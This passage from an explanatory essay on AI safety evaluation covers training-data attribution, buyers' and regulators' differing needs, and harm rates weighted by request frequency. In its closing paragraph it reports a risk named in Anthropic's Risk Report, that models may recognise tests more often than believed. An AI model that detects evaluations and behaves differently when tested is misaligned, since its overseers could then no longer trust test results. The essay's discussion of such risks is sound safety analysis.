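Biderman and colleagues also warn that researchers who trace behaviour to training data often confuse two questions: how removing an example would change models on average if developers reshuffled the data and retrained, and how that example affected one particular model. An example seen near the end of training may have strongly influenced the finished model but have a smaller average effect across runs in which it could appear at any point. Developers need the average effect to improve their training recipe, but investigating one model's failure requires knowing the example's effect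 on that model.

Critics reply that AI has improved enormously through trial and error, and that neural networks may be too complex for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues accept the first point but argue that such progress is fragile because success with one model gives limited guidance about the next. Their evidence for the alternative is strongest for text prediction and memorisation. It is still unclear whether the approach will work as well for safety.

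### When the finished model is what matters

A hospital choosing between two AI models needs to know which is safer, but it doesn't need to know why. The same is true of a developer choosing one to build an agent on, as in the case Wang and colleagues describe. Biderman and colleagues agree that studying finished models is useful for product assurance and legal compliance.

For these purposes, selection bias is not a flaw. If a careful company's models are safer for many reasons, the buyer benefits from all of them. Adjusting the scores for capability or base model could mislead the buyer by hiding real advantages.

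The buyer still needs a test that reflects its own use. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting benchmark results by how often people make each kind of request:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

The older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, hateful requests made up 0.14% of the total and sexual ones 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the fraction the model answered gives about 7 answers per 100,000 requests for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. The paper's table implies 120 for sexual content, which does not match its inputs. A school and a publisher would receive different mixtures of requests, so the same model could be safe enough for one and not for the other.

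Regulators often need the same information as buyers. To decide whether a model may go on sale, they have to judge how dangerous it is, whatever the cause. But to decide whether to require a type of safety training, they need to know what effect that training has, and comparisons of finished products are poor evidence of that.

Knowing how a model was trained can also help when tests are unreliable. Two models may give the same answers in every test and still behave differently in new situations, as Frauen and colleagues note in discussing safety audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence from both testing and training to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread faults that nobody has noticed. Two of its four supporting claims rest on tests of the models and experience with earlier ones, and the report describes such faults as "unlikely" in both. The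 other two claims concern training processes and are worded more weakly, as "somewhat unlikely".

The weaker wording suggests that evidence about training does not yet give developers much confidence. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, even a buyer who cares only about the finished model has a reason to ask how the developer trained it.
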